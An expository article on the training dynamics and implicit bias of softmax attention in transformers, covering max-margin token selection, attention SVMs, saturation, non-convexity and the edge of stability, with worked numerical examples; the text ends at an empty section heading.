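# Training dynamics and implicit bias of attention in transformers

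## What is trained in an attention layer, and what does implicit bias mean?

A transformer is a neural network that processes a sequence of vectors, called tokens, which may represent words, word fragments or patches of an image. Its central component, the attention layer, combines the tokens by taking weighted averages of them. Training adjusts the parameters that determine those weights in many small steps, each meant to reduce the error on example data. Many parameter settings usually fit the examples equally well, but a given training method ends up near particular ones. Researchers call this tendency implicit bias. Since 2023, theorists have worked out the implicit bias of attention, mostly for a single layer, by extending an older theory of linear classifiers.

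### From a sequence of tokens to a single query

Take T tokens x₁, …, x_T, each a vector of d numbers, and stack them as the rows of a matrix X. In the design that Vaswani, Shazeer and colleagues (2017), in *Attention Is All You Need*, introduced, three trainable matrices Q, K and V turn each token x into a query Qᵀx, a key Kᵀx and a value Vᵀx. To compute the output for token x_j, the layer compares its query with the key of every token x_t. Each comparison is a dot product, and the result is a logit:

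a_t = (Qᵀx_j)·(Kᵀx_t) = x_jᵀ W x_t, with W = QKᵀ.

The queries and keys matter only through this product W, the key-query matrix. The softmax function then converts the logits into attention probabilities, which are positive and sum to one:

π_t = exp(a_t) / (exp(a₁) + … + exp(a_T)).

The output for x_j is the average of the values Vᵀx_t, weighted by π_t. For all tokens at once, the layer computes softmax(XWXᵀ)XV, with softmax acting on each row.

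Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Multiplying the logits by ten gives the first token more than 0.9999 of the weight, so a further small change in W hardly alters the output, a state called saturation. Vaswani and colleagues suspected that saturation would hinder training because the gradients become extremely small, so they divided the logits by the square root of the key dimension to keep them moderate. The theory usually omits that constant because a rescaled W can absorb it.

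Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, cut the layer down to a form that they could analyse. They add one trainable vector p to the input. In practice p could be the extra token whose output a text classifier uses for its prediction, or a "prompt" vector that adapts a finished model to a new task. Only the output at p matters for the prediction, so one row of the attention computation is enough. They also shrink the value matrix V to a single vector v, which serves as a linear output layer and makes the output a single number:

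f(X) = v·Xᵀ softmax(XWᵀp).

Written as a sum, f(X) = π₁(v·x₁) + … + π_T(v·x_T). The vector v assigns a number to each token, and p and W determine the weights π₁, …, π_T used to average those numbers.

Since the model depends on p and W only through the product Wᵀp, training one amounts to training the other. Suppose one run trains W with a fixed non-zero query u in place of p, and another trains p with W fixed as the identity. By the chain rule, the gradient with respect to W is u times the transposed gradient with respect to p. If W starts at u p(0)ᵀ/‖u‖² and its step size is that of p divided by ‖u‖², then W equals u p(t)ᵀ/‖u‖² after every step t, so the two runs always compute the same function. This equivalence requires all inputs to share one query. In self-attention the query is a token that differs from input to input, so W has to be studied directly. *Transformers as Support Vector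 Machines* (Tarzanagh, Li and colleagues, 2023) does this, using the convention W = KQᵀ, the transpose of the matrix above.

The reduction leaves out most of a transformer. The original model had six encoder layers and six decoder layers, and each attention block ran eight attention computations, called heads, in parallel. Each layer also contained a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), a small network that acts on every token separately. Residual connections added each block's input to its output, and normalisation then rescaled the sum. The one-query model omits both, which *An Introduction to Transformers* (2023) describes as making the model more stable and easier to train. The reduction can keep information about word order, because transformers commonly add it to the token vectors before the first layer.

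### Loss, gradient descent and convexity

Suppose the data consist of n inputs X_i with labels y_i equal to +1 or −1, and the sign of f(X_i) is the predicted label. Then y_i f(X_i) is positive exactly when the prediction is right. The training loss averages a decreasing function ℓ of this quantity:

L(θ) = (1/n) Σ ℓ(y_i f(X_i; θ)),

where θ stands for all trainable parameters. Common choices are the logistic loss ℓ(u) = log(1 + e^(−u)) and the exponential loss ℓ(u) = e^(−u), which are nearly equal for large u.

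Gradient descent repeats the update θ(t+1) = θ(t) − η∇L(θ(t)), where η is the step size and the gradient ∇L points in the direction of steepest increase in L. Gradient flow is the limit of infinitely small steps, a smooth curve that obeys dθ/dt = −∇L(θ). Theorists often prove a result for the flow first, because they can then use calculus and ignore errors due to the step size.

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph. On a convex loss, every point with zero gradient is a global minimum. A non-convex loss can have several valleys of different depths, and the starting point may determine which one gradient descent enters. The logistic loss is convex for a linear model but non-convex in p for the one-query attention model, even when v is fixed. Convexity does not guarantee that a minimum exists. For example, e^(−u) is convex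 but decreases forever without reaching zero.

### Implicit bias in logistic regression

Least squares gives the simplest case of implicit bias. Suppose we want weights with w₁ + w₂ = 2. Infinitely many pairs fit exactly, but every gradient of the squared error is a multiple of (1, 1), so gradient descent from the origin can only reach the solution (1, 1), which is the shortest. The loss doesn't include the length of w, so the preference for the shortest solution comes from the algorithm and its starting point. *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms* (Vardi, 2022) surveys the evidence that such biases help explain why networks with more parameters than training examples still do well on new data.

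Classification is different because there may be no solution to reach. Suppose a linear classifier predicts the sign of w·x and the data are linearly separable, meaning that some vector w* satisfies y_i w*·x_i > 0 for every example. Moving any w slightly in the direction of w* raises every y_i w·x_i and lowers the loss, so the gradient is never zero and the loss has no finite minimiser. In *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable Data*, Soudry, Hoffer and colleagues (2017) proved that gradient descent with a small enough step size drives the loss to zero while the length of w grows without bound. The prediction depends only on the direction w/‖w‖, so the useful question is which direction w approaches.

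Their answer is the hard-margin support vector machine (SVM), a much older method of classification. It solves

minimise ‖w‖ subject to y_i w·x_i ≥ 1 for every i.

Call the solution ŵ. Its boundary, the set where ŵ·x = 0, correctly separates the two classes and keeps the nearest example as far away as possible, at a distance of 1/‖ŵ‖. This distance is the margin. For losses with an exponential tail, Soudry and colleagues showed that

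w(t) = ŵ log t + ρ(t),

where the remainder ρ(t) stays bounded for almost all datasets and grows no faster than log log t for the rest. Dividing by the length leaves the direction of ŵ in the limit, whatever the starting point.

This happens because gradient descent on the exponential loss moves w in the direction of each y_i x_i with strength exp(−y_i w·x_i). As w grows, the examples nearest the boundary, called the support vectors, contribute exponentially more than the others. In the long run, w is a sum of the support vectors with non-negative coefficients. A vector of that form that also meets the constraints is the SVM solution.

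Two points are enough to watch this happen. Let x₁ = (1, 0) have label +1 and x₂ = (0, −2) have label −1. The summed exponential loss is e^(−w₁) + e^(−2w₂), and gradient flow obeys dw₁/dt = e^(−w₁) and dw₂/dt = 2e^(−2w₂). From the origin, the exact solution is

w₁(t) = log(1 + t), w₂(t) = ½ log(1 + 4t).

The SVM constraints are w₁ ≥ 1 and 2w₂ ≥ 1, so ŵ = (1, ½), at an angle of 26.6° to the first axis. The first movement is along (1, 2), at 63.4°, because the longer vector x₂ contributes more to the initial gradient.

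| Time t | Weights w(t) | Length | Angle | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.69, 0.80) | 1.06 | 49.3° | 0.70 |
| 100 | (4.62, 3.00) | 5.50 | 33.0° | 0.012 |
| 10⁶ | (13.8, 7.60) | 15.8 | 28.8° | 1.25 × 10⁻⁶ |
| 10¹² | (27.6, 14.5) | 31.2 | 27.7° | 1.25 × 10⁻¹² |

For large t the solution is close to (1, ½) log t + (0, log 2), which has the form given by the theorem. The fixed remainder (0, log 2) matters less as log t grows, but log t grows so slowly that at t = 10¹² the direction is still more than a degree from its limit. In general the loss falls like 1/t and the error in direction only like 1/log t, so the direction can keep improving long after the loss looks negligible.

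It is less clear how much this slowness matters in practice. Vardi cites a proof by Ohad Shamir that gradient descent reaches a good margin on most of the data far earlier, which is enough for good predictions. Changing the algorithm can also help. According to *On the Two Faces of Adam in Separable Linear Classification* (2026), if each gradient is divided by its length, the gap in the margin shrinks at a rate of 1/t instead of 1/log t. *Improved Convergence of Large Stepsize Gradient Descent for Logistic Regression* (2026) proves that, with a constant step size of 1/ε, the number of steps needed to reach a target accuracy ε grows only as a power of log(1/ε).

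The limit depends on the algorithm as well as the data. Adam, the optimiser that Vaswani and colleagues used for the first transformers, rescales each coordinate of the update separately. On linear models, Adam without the small constant that prevents division by zero maximises a margin that measures the size of w by its largest coordinate in absolute value, instead of its Euclidean length. *The Implicit Bias of Adam and Muon on Smooth Homogeneous Neural Networks* (Gronich and Vardi, 2026) extended that result to a class of deep networks, assuming that the direction of the weights converges and the learning rate decays.

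### The regularisation path

The regularisation path gives a way to study the limit without following any algorithm. For each radius R, let w̄(R) be the point of lowest loss among all w with ‖w‖ ≤ R. The path is the curve that w̄(R) traces as R grows. For separable data and an exponential loss, the direction of w̄(R) also tends to that of the SVM solution. When ‖w‖ is fixed at a large value, the example with the smallest margin accounts for almost the entire loss, so the best direction is the one that makes the smallest margin as large as possible.

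In *Gradient descent follows the regularization path for general losses*, Ji, Dudík and colleagues (2020) proved that, for linear classifiers, if either gradient descent or the regularisation path converges in direction, both converge in direction to the same limit. The theorem covers every convex loss that decreases strictly to zero, provided that the total loss never attains its infimum and the step size is small.

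The proof relies mainly on convexity. On a convex loss, a small enough gradient step never increases the distance to a point whose loss is lower than the loss after the step. The point w̄(R) has the lowest loss in the ball of radius R, so gradient descent cannot move away from w̄(R) while it remains inside that ball. If the iterates settled into a different direction from the path, they would eventually have to move away from w̄(R) before leaving the ball.

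The shared limit is not always the SVM solution. In the two-point example, if the loss falls like 1/u instead of e^(−u), both curves converge to an angle of 38.4° and the margin drops from 0.89 to 0.78. The exponential tail produces the maximum margin. In attention, softmax also has an exponential tail, and Tarzanagh and colleagues used it to show that the direction of p can approach the solution of a different SVM, one that separates a chosen token from the rest of its sequence.

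In a non-convex problem the distance argument fails, and gradient descent can move in a different direction from the regularisation path. Suppose a loss in one variable has a hump at zero and slopes down towards 1 on the far left and towards 0 on the far right. For large R the regularisation path lies on the right, where the loss is lowest. Gradient descent with small steps from a point left of the hump keeps moving left, because it follows the local slope, whereas the regularisation path is defined by comparing all points within the radius. Tarzanagh and colleagues found the same difference in attention. Under mild conditions the regularisation path moves towards selecting the best token in each sequence, while gradient descent often converges to a direction that is only locally optimal. A theorem about the regularisation path of attention is therefore weaker evidence about training than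 the same theorem would be for logistic regression.

### Homogeneous networks and KKT points

Part of the linear theory carries over to deep networks that are homogeneous. A model is homogeneous of order L if multiplying all its parameters by c > 0 multiplies its output by c^L. A network with two layers of weights, no bias terms and the activation max(0, z) has order 2, so doubling every weight quadruples the output. As in the linear case, the direction of θ alone decides the predicted labels, and the matching margin problem is

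minimise ½‖θ‖² subject to y_i f(X_i; θ) ≥ 1 for every i.

Because f is no longer linear in θ, this problem is generally non-convex, and theorists settle for a weaker kind of solution called a Karush–Kuhn–Tucker (KKT) point. A KKT point satisfies the constraints and the equation θ = Σ λ_i y_i ∇f(X_i; θ), with coefficients λ_i ≥ 0 that are zero unless constraint i holds with equality. It is the constrained counterpart of a point with zero gradient. In the two-point example, (1, ½) = 1·(1, 0) + ¼·(0, 2), so ŵ is a KKT point with coefficients 1 and ¼. In a convex problem such as that one, a KKT point is a global optimum.

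Lyu and Li (2019), in *Gradient Descent Maximizes the Margin of Homogeneous Neural Networks*, assumed a homogeneous network, a loss with an exponential tail, and that training reaches a loss low enough to imply that every training example is classified correctly. From then on, under gradient flow, a smoothed version of the margin divided by ‖θ‖^L never decreases. The length of θ grows like (log t)^(1/L), and any limit of its direction is the direction of a KKT point of the margin problem. They also trained convolutional networks on the MNIST handwritten digits. The normalised margin kept rising after the networks had fitted the data, reaching about 1.8 × 10⁻⁴ after 10,000 passes through the data at a constant step size, and about 1.2 × 10⁻³ when the step size increased as the loss fell.

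A KKT point can still be a poor solution. In *On Margin Maximization in Linear and ReLU Networks*, Vardi, Shamir and Srebro (2021) constructed a dataset on which gradient flow in a two-layer network with the activation max(0, z) converges, with positive probability over the random start, to a KKT point that is not even locally optimal. For fully connected linear networks of any depth, they proved that gradient flow converges to a global optimum. The claim that gradient descent maximises the margin is therefore accurate for linear models but too strong for most others.

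Residual connections break exact homogeneity because they add terms of different orders. *Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent for Non-Homogeneous Deep Networks* (Cai, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) extends the KKT result to nearly homogeneous networks, including many with residual connections, once the loss is small enough relative to the departure from homogeneity. Neither theorem covers the one-query attention model in which only p is trained, because f(X) is an average of the fixed numbers v·x_t and stays bounded however long p becomes.

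## Why is the training of attention hard to analyse?

A theory of training should predict whether a run converges, which solution it approaches, how fast, and through what stages. Soudry and colleagues answered most of these questions for logistic regression on separable data. Stages matter more in transformers, where the loss can stay flat for a long time and then drop quickly. Nobody has a comparable theory for attention in general, and most of the reasons appear even in examples with one or two trainable parameters.

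### Softmax alone makes the loss non-convex

Take one sequence of two tokens and let the query p be a single number. Give the tokens keys of 1 and 0, so that p is also the logit gap between them. Give them scores of 1 and 0, where a token's score is the label times the output layer's value on that token. The better token then receives the attention probability σ(p) = 1/(1 + e^(−p)). With the linear loss ℓ(u) = −u, the training loss is

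L(p) = −σ(p).

This curve falls from 0 on the far left to −1 on the far right. Its second derivative, −σ(1 − σ)(1 − 2σ), is negative for p < 0 and positive for p > 0. The loss is therefore concave where attention gives more weight to the worse token and convex where it gives more weight to the better one. Since ℓ is linear, this non-convexity can only come from the softmax.

The slope is never zero here, so gradient descent always moves towards the better token. A third token can add a second valley. With keys −1, 0 and 1 and scores 0.5, 0 and 1, the loss peaks near p = −1, and a run that starts left of the peak ends on the token with score 0.5.

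Even a loss with a single valley is harder to analyse if it is not convex. On a convex loss, moving a distance D can lower the loss by at most D times the size of the slope at the starting point. The loss −σ(p) violates this bound. At p = −10 its slope has size 4.5 × 10⁻⁵, so if it were convex, lowering it by almost 1 would require moving at least 22,000 units. In fact, moving 20 units to p = 10 is enough. Convergence proofs for convex losses depend on this bound, and so does the proof by Ji and colleagues that gradient descent follows the regularisation path.

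### Saturation

To see where such small slopes come from, write s for the vector of attention probabilities and a for the vector of logits. Taking logarithms of the softmax gives

log s_i = a_i − log(e^(a₁) + … + e^(a_T)).

The derivative of the right-hand side with respect to a_j is 1 − s_j if i = j and −s_j otherwise. Multiplying by s_i gives ∂s_i/∂a_j, and collecting these derivatives in a matrix gives the softmax Jacobian,

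J = diag(s) − ssᵀ.

Each row of J sums to zero, because adding the same constant to every logit does not change s. If one entry of s is close to 1 and the rest are close to 0, every entry of J is close to 0.

Now let γ_t be the score of token t. The label times the output is the weighted average γ̄ = s₁γ₁ + … + s_Tγ_T, and its derivative with respect to the logit a_j is

s_j(γ_j − γ̄).

The gradient with respect to a token's logit equals the token's score advantage over the average, multiplied by the attention the token already has. If the best token has almost no attention, this gradient is therefore close to zero.

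In the two-token example, gradient flow obeys dp/dt = σ(p)(1 − σ(p)). If the gap starts at g in favour of the wrong token, closing it takes time 2g + e^g − e^(−g), which is the integral of 1/(σ(p)(1 − σ(p))) = 2 + e^p + e^(−p) from −g to 0.

| Gap in favour of the wrong token | Slope | Time to return to equal attention |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.105 | 11 |
| 5 | 0.0066 | 158 |
| 10 | 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ | 22,046 |
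| 20 | 2.1 × 10⁻⁹ | 4.9 × 10⁸ |

When the gap starts at 10, shrinking it to 9 takes 63% of the total time. The loss curve would look flat over the first 10,000 time units, so an observer could easily think the run had converged.

*Self-Adjust Softmax* (2025) attributes slow training to these vanishing derivatives and says the problem is worse in models that stack many attention layers. *Different Layers, Different Manifolds* (2026) explains how a model could reach this state. Growing singular values in the attention matrices can inflate the logits, and large logits saturate the softmax. If the attention matrices must keep orthonormal columns and the inputs are bounded, the size of J stays above a positive constant. If a looser constraint lets the singular values grow, some weights make J arbitrarily small. These bounds show that saturation can happen, but the paper offers it only as a plausible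 cause of the instability it observed.

Attention that has saturated on the wrong tokens can also recover. *Syntax vs. Semantics* (2026) followed a transformer that learned variable assignment first and addition from step 1,500. Early in training, attention was concentrated on syntactic tokens such as LET and the equals sign, and accuracy was low. Attention to those tokens then weakened until the operands received more, and accuracy rose quickly. In the two-token example, gradient flow cannot escape saturation faster because the scores are fixed and only p is trained. In a whole transformer, other weights also change and can shift both the scores and the logits. An algorithm such as Adam, which divides each update by the recent size of the gradient, can also speed up recovery, even with two tokens.

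### The best loss may lie at infinity

Softmax never assigns a probability of exactly zero. As long as the weights are finite, some attention leaks to worse tokens and the output falls short of the best score. Sheen, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Implicit Regularization of Gradient Flow on One-Layer Softmax Attention*, write the lowest possible loss as

L* = (1/n) Σ ℓ(γ_i,opt),

where γ_i,opt is the highest token score in sequence i. If the weights can separate the best tokens from the rest, the loss approaches L* as they grow in such a direction, but it never reaches L*. In logistic regression the corresponding limit is zero. Here it is usually positive, because the output can't exceed the best token's score: with the exponential loss and best scores of 1, L* is about 0.37.

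Convergence therefore involves several separate claims. The loss may converge while the length of the weights diverges, and whether their direction settles needs its own proof. Sheen and colleagues prove that the loss converges and the length diverges under their conditions on the data and the starting point. They also identify the limit of a suitably scaled version of the weights, but they assume that this limit exists.

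For smooth non-convex losses, the general theory of gradient descent guarantees that the gradient becomes small at some point during training. This guarantee is weak for attention because the gradient becomes small far from the origin in nearly every direction, including directions that select the wrong token.

Whether a finite minimum exists depends on the task and the loss. With token values of 1 and 0, squared error and a target of 0.7, the optimum is at a logit gap of 0.85. With a target of 1, no finite gap is optimal. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* (2026) studied a task where attention must find a matching token and copy from it, and found that finite solutions exist in some cases but not in others. Even so, in a range of settings gradient descent sent the weights to infinity along a margin-maximising direction. We cannot tell these outcomes apart from the loss value, so a theory has to follow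 the path of training.

### Products of trained matrices

The examples so far trained only one factor. A real attention layer multiplies the query matrix Q by the key matrix K, and then multiplies the attention probabilities by trained values. Replace the two matrices by numbers k and q, and suppose that their product should equal 1:

L(k, q) = ½(kq − 1)².

The gradient is (kq − 1)(q, k), which vanishes at the origin. The origin is a saddle point, because the loss decreases along the line k = q and increases along k = −q. Gradient flow is slow near it. From k = q = 0.001, the loss stays above 0.4 for 5.8 time units and then falls to 0.005 by time 8.0. This is the simplest model of a plateau followed by a sudden drop. The same thing happens with matrices, because the gradient of each factor contains the other factor, so neither K nor Q receives any gradient if both are zero.

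The example also has infinitely many solutions, all pairs (c, 1/c). Gradient flow keeps k² − q² constant, so the starting point determines which solution it reaches. For matrices, any invertible A gives a new pair, QA and K(A⁻¹)ᵀ, with the same product QKᵀ. All these pairs compute the same function but behave differently in training. At (c, 1/c), the largest second derivative of the loss in any direction is c² + 1/c², which is 2 at (1, 1) and about 16 at (4, ¼). Gradient descent therefore needs steps about eight times smaller to remain stable near the second solution. Finite steps also change k² − q², with each step multiplying it by 1 − η²(kq − 1)².

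Balasubramanian (2026) showed in *Unbiased Gradients, Moving Stability Boundaries* that training an attention model can reduce exactly to this example. The model has one layer and no softmax, and its input is a single linear-regression problem. If gradient descent starts on one of certain planes in the space of parameters, it stays on that plane. Training there is, after rescaling, exactly gradient descent on the squared error of a product of two numbers, whatever the step size.

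A softmax layer can also reduce to a product of matrices. In *Training Dynamics of Softmax Self-Attention*, Goel, Soltanolkotabi and Bartlett (2026) considered tokens drawn from a Gaussian distribution. As the number of tokens grows, the softmax average becomes a linear function of the query, and the training loss becomes a squared error in the product of the value and key-query matrices. Doubling one matrix and halving the other then leaves the loss unchanged.

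With finitely many tokens, the Jacobian couples the two parts. Varre, Rofin and Flammarion (2026), in *Gradient Flow Polarizes Softmax Outputs towards Low-Entropy Solutions*, study a model whose output is β = Vs, where the columns of V are trainable value vectors and s is the softmax of trainable logits a. If g is the gradient of the loss with respect to β, gradient flow obeys

dV/dt = −g sᵀ, da/dt = −(diag(s) − ssᵀ)Vᵀg.

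Each value vector changes at a rate proportional to its attention, and the logits change only if the value vectors differ. Many pairs of V and s also give the same β. For example, attention can be uniform over vectors whose average is β, or concentrated on a single vector equal to β. The loss is the same in both cases, so only the dynamics determine which one training reaches.

### Softmax attention is not homogeneous

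The margin theorem of Lyu and Li shows that a theory can cope with products and non-convexity if the model is homogeneous. Scaling the weights of such a model never changes the sign of its output. In attention it can. Take a sequence with one token of key 1 and value 1, and three tokens of key 0 and value −1. The output is

f(p) = (e^p − 3)/(e^p + 3),

which is negative for p below log 3 ≈ 1.1 and positive above. At p = 1 and p = 2 the query has the same direction, yet the predicted labels differ. The normalised margin of the homogeneous theory is no help either: because the output is bounded, that margin tends to zero as the weights grow in any direction.

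In 2022 Vardi still described implicit bias in non-homogeneous networks as poorly understood. For transformers, the obstacle is the softmax rather than attention itself. The 2025 theorem of Cai and colleagues for nearly homogeneous networks covers linear attention, which omits the softmax, and attention that replaces it with the activation max(0, z). The theorem excludes softmax attention and normalisation layers because their outputs are bounded. Their natural order would therefore be zero, and the definition of near-homogeneity is only useful for orders of at least one.

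One way around this difficulty is to analyse the logits inside the softmax. They are linear in p, so doubling p doubles the gap between any two of them. A margin between tokens is therefore meaningful even when a margin between examples is not, which is why the SVM of Tarzanagh and colleagues separates tokens.

### In a deep model the inputs move

Single-layer theory treats the token vectors as fixed data. In a deeper model, every attention layer after the first receives vectors that earlier layers are still learning to produce. The logit between tokens j and t in such a layer is a = x_jᵀWx_t, and it changes at the rate

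da/dt = x_jᵀ(dW/dt)x_t + (dx_j/dt)ᵀWx_t + x_jᵀW(dx_t/dt).

With fixed inputs, only the first term is present. The other two contain W, so if W grows without bound, smaller and smaller changes in the inputs can disturb the logits. The solution of an SVM that separates tokens also shifts when the token vectors change, because they are its data. A proof for a deep model must therefore show that the inputs settle faster than W grows, or control these terms in another way. Trainable token embeddings cause the same difficulty in a single layer.

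According to Goel and colleagues, earlier theory avoided this coupling. Many papers replaced the softmax with a linear function, and many assumed unlimited data. Those that kept the softmax studied one layer or trained the layers one at a time. Goel and colleagues were the first to prove convergence for softmax layers trained together at any depth, though only for a linear-regression task and with an optimiser designed for the proof.

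### Training as analysed and training as practised

Tarzanagh and colleagues prove their results for full-batch gradient descent with a small step size and no weight decay. *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism* requires η ≤ 1/L_p, where L_p is an upper bound on the curvature of the loss. This bound contains the fourth power of the size of the input matrix X. For the logistic loss, with v and W of norm 1 and inputs of norm 10, L_p is 5,500, so η can be at most 0.00018. Because L_p covers the worst case over all p, a larger step may be safe. Other analyses use gradient flow. Varre and colleagues acknowledge that gradient flow leaves out discrete steps, adaptive step sizes and noise, but argue that it captures the main behaviour.

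The stability limit on the step size η depends on the local curvature. The Hessian is the matrix of second derivatives of the loss, and its largest eigenvalue λ is called the sharpness. On a quadratic loss, each step of gradient descent multiplies the distance from the minimum along the sharpest direction by 1 − ηλ. If η exceeds 2/λ, this factor is below −1 and the iterates overshoot the minimum by more each time. Below the limit, the descent lemma guarantees that the loss decreases at every step, and many convergence proofs start from this guarantee.

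In 2021 Jeremy Cohen and colleagues found that during full-batch training of neural networks, the sharpness rises until it is close to the limit of 2/η and then hovers there. The loss goes up and down from step to step but falls over longer periods. They named this regime the edge of stability.

Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, looked for the edge of stability in language models of 43 million to 787 million parameters, trained on small batches with AdamW (Adam with weight decay). They examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 runs. At each checkpoint they replaced the loss with its quadratic approximation, added just enough curvature to cancel any negative eigenvalues, and simulated training at several learning rates. At many checkpoints the simulation diverged at a learning rate close to the one in use. In one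 example it stayed bounded at 0.8 and 1.0 times the actual rate but diverged at 1.2 times. After a large enough cut in the learning rate, the runs moved away from the edge and did not return.

The same measurements show that non-convexity persists throughout training. The smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian was generally negative, though after the initial warm-up its magnitude was less than a tenth of the largest eigenvalue's. Even this small negative curvature makes the quadratic approximation diverge at every learning rate, while the real run remains stable, so a proof based on a local quadratic approximation would predict the wrong outcome.

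*Taming Curvature* (Ramasinghe, Thalaiyasingam et al., 2026) tracked the sharpness during the training of models with billions of parameters, using a Hessian rescaled by Adam's step sizes. Sudden jumps in the loss coincided with surges in this sharpness, mostly while the learning rate was still rising. The sharpness also increased with depth.

The two-token example behaves in the opposite way, with curvature that peaks at 0.096 near p = 1.3 and falls to 4.5 × 10⁻⁵ at p = 10. Training therefore moves away from the edge as attention saturates. In a transformer that stays near the edge, either some attention remains unsaturated or other weights supply the curvature. Analysing the training of the attention weights alone is not enough to determine which.

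Smaller steps would restore the assumptions but slow down training. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained three small image classifiers, one of them a transformer, for 200,000 steps at learning rates from 10⁻⁷ to 1. At low rates, different versions of momentum gave almost identical results once the rates were rescaled, as expected if training follows gradient flow. But the loss barely fell, partly because a fixed number of small steps moves the weights only a short distance. At intermediate rates, the loss fell much faster and the sharpness rose. The gradient-flow approximation began to fail as the runs approached the edge of stability.

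Sampling small batches also complicates the analysis because each batch has its own curvature. *Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) explains that the sharpness of the full loss can therefore be misleading. Balasubramanian gives an exact example in linear attention, where the average update equals the full-batch update, and the full-batch update keeps the parameters inside a bounded region. With batches of one, two and four, nearly 100%, 96% and 7% of simulated runs left that region within 500 steps. Cai and colleagues' language models were near the edge less often at small batch sizes, which seems to be the reverse. However, Balasubramanian held the step size fixed, whereas Cai and colleagues adjusted the learning rate along with the batch size.

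Weight decay changes the destination as well as the path. Add a decay term to the two-token example, so that

dp/dt = σ(p)(1 − σ(p)) − 0.001p.

With decay, the logit gap settles at 5.24 instead of growing forever, and the better token then has 99.5% of the attention. Starting from a gap of 10 in favour of the wrong token, attention becomes equal after about 690 time units instead of 22,046, because decay shrinks p while the gradient is still negligible. Some large models also normalise or clip queries and keys to limit their dot products, which Ramasinghe and colleagues note is a common way to stabilise training. Both practices keep the logits finite, so a theorem about weights of infinite length can at most describe a trend that training follows until decay, normalisation or clipping stops it.

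## Which token does gradient descent select when only the attention weights are trained?

If the output vector v and the matrix W are fixed and gradient descent changes only the query p, training can change only how much attention each token receives. In the limit, a single token per sequence may receive all of it. In *Max-Margin Token Selection in Attention Mechanism*, Tarzanagh and colleagues worked out which token that can be. The selected token depends on where p starts, so it need not be the best one.

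### Token scores and the attention SVM

Let k_it = Wx_it be the key of token t in sequence i, so that its logit is p·k_it. The score of the token is

γ_it = y_i v·x_it,

and the loss depends on the average of the scores, weighted by the attention probabilities s_it. It is lowest when all the attention goes to the optimal token, the one with the highest score in its sequence. The query p acts only on the keys, however, and the theorems hold for any combination of keys and scores. A token can have an excellent score and a key that is hard to single out.

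To describe how hard it is, choose one token α_i from each sequence, optimal or not, and solve

minimise ‖p‖ subject to p·(k_iα_i − k_it) ≥ 1 for every i and every t ≠ α_i.

The attention SVM finds the shortest query, p̂(α), that puts the logit of every chosen token at least 1 above the other logits in its sequence. Multiplying p̂(α) by R widens these gaps in proportion, so the attention on each chosen token tends to one as R grows. When the chosen tokens are the optimal ones, p̂(α) points in the globally optimal direction.

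The problem has a solution only if some query separates the chosen tokens from the others. Such a query exists for the optimal tokens if W is invertible, all labels are +1 and each sequence has a single best token. Let g be the smallest difference in score between a best token and any other token in its sequence. The query p that satisfies Wᵀp = v/g then gives p·(k_opt − k_t) = v·(x_opt − x_t)/g, which is at least 1. With mixed labels, there may be no separating query. If two sequences contain the same two tokens but have opposite labels, the best token of one sequence is the worst of the other, and no single query can rank the tokens both ways.

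### The margin comes from the softmax

In logistic regression, gradient descent's convergence to the maximum-margin solution depends on the loss having an exponential tail. For attention, Tarzanagh and colleagues assume only that the loss is strictly decreasing and that, on every bounded interval, its slope is bounded and does not change abruptly. The linear loss ℓ(u) = −u meets these conditions.

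To see why, write p = Ru with u a unit vector, and let m_it = u·(k_iα_i − k_it) be the gap between the chosen token and token t per unit of length. If all the gaps are positive and R is large, token t receives attention of about e^(−Rm_it). The average score then falls short of γ_iα_i by about Σ_t (γ_iα_i − γ_it)e^(−Rm_it). This shortfall is tiny, so the loss is practically a straight line over it:

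L(Ru) − L_α ≈ (1/n) Σ_i |ℓ′(γ_iα_i)| Σ_{t≠α_i} (γ_iα_i − γ_it) e^(−Rm_it),

where L_α is the loss when each chosen token has all the attention. The exponentials come from the softmax. The loss contributes only the factors |ℓ′(γ_iα_i)|, which stay fixed as R grows. In logistic regression, by contrast, y_i w·x_i goes to infinity during training and the slope of the loss shrinks with it, so the tail of the loss determines which examples matter.

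Making the loss steeper for one sequence by a fixed factor cannot change the limit. A factor of 100, for example, has the same effect as narrowing that sequence's logit gaps by log 100 ≈ 4.6, which is a large change when the gaps are around 10 but negligible when they are around 1,000.

The two-point example of logistic regression has a direct counterpart in attention, with two sequences of two tokens each. The best token has key (1, 0) in one sequence and (0, 2) in the other, with a score of 1 in both. The other tokens have key (0, 0) and score 0. The attention SVM requires p₁ ≥ 1 and 2p₂ ≥ 1, so its solution is (1, ½), at 26.6° to the first axis. Under gradient flow from the origin on the summed linear loss, p is about (13.8, 7.60) at time 10⁶, an angle of 28.8°. Logistic regression with the exponential loss had the same weights at that time, to this precision. Replacing the exponential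 loss with one that falls like 1/u moved the limit in logistic regression to 38.4°, but in the attention model the limit is still 26.6° with the loss 1/(1 + u).

The theorem does not cover squared error, which increases again once the output passes its target. *Gaussian Match-and-Copy* nevertheless proves the margin-maximising behaviour seen in its experiments, for a minimal attention model and under extra technical assumptions. The Frobenius norm of the key-query matrix grows like ½‖Ŵ‖ log t, where Ŵ is the maximum-margin solution. The factor of ½ arises because the error is proportional to the leaked attention, which is e^(−m) for a gap of m, so the squared error falls like e^(−2m).

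The loss does affect the path to the limit. Suppose the best tokens of two sequences have scores of 1 and 3, all other tokens score 0, and equally little attention leaks away from both best tokens. Each sequence pulls on p in proportion to |ℓ′(γ)|γ, where γ is the score of its best token. With the linear loss, the pulls are in the ratio 1 to 3. With the logistic loss, they are 0.269 and 0.142, so the sequence with the lower score pulls harder. Tarzanagh and colleagues found this reversal in simulations, where early in training p leaned towards the high-scoring token under the linear loss and towards the low-scoring token under the logistic loss.

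### The regularisation path finds the best tokens

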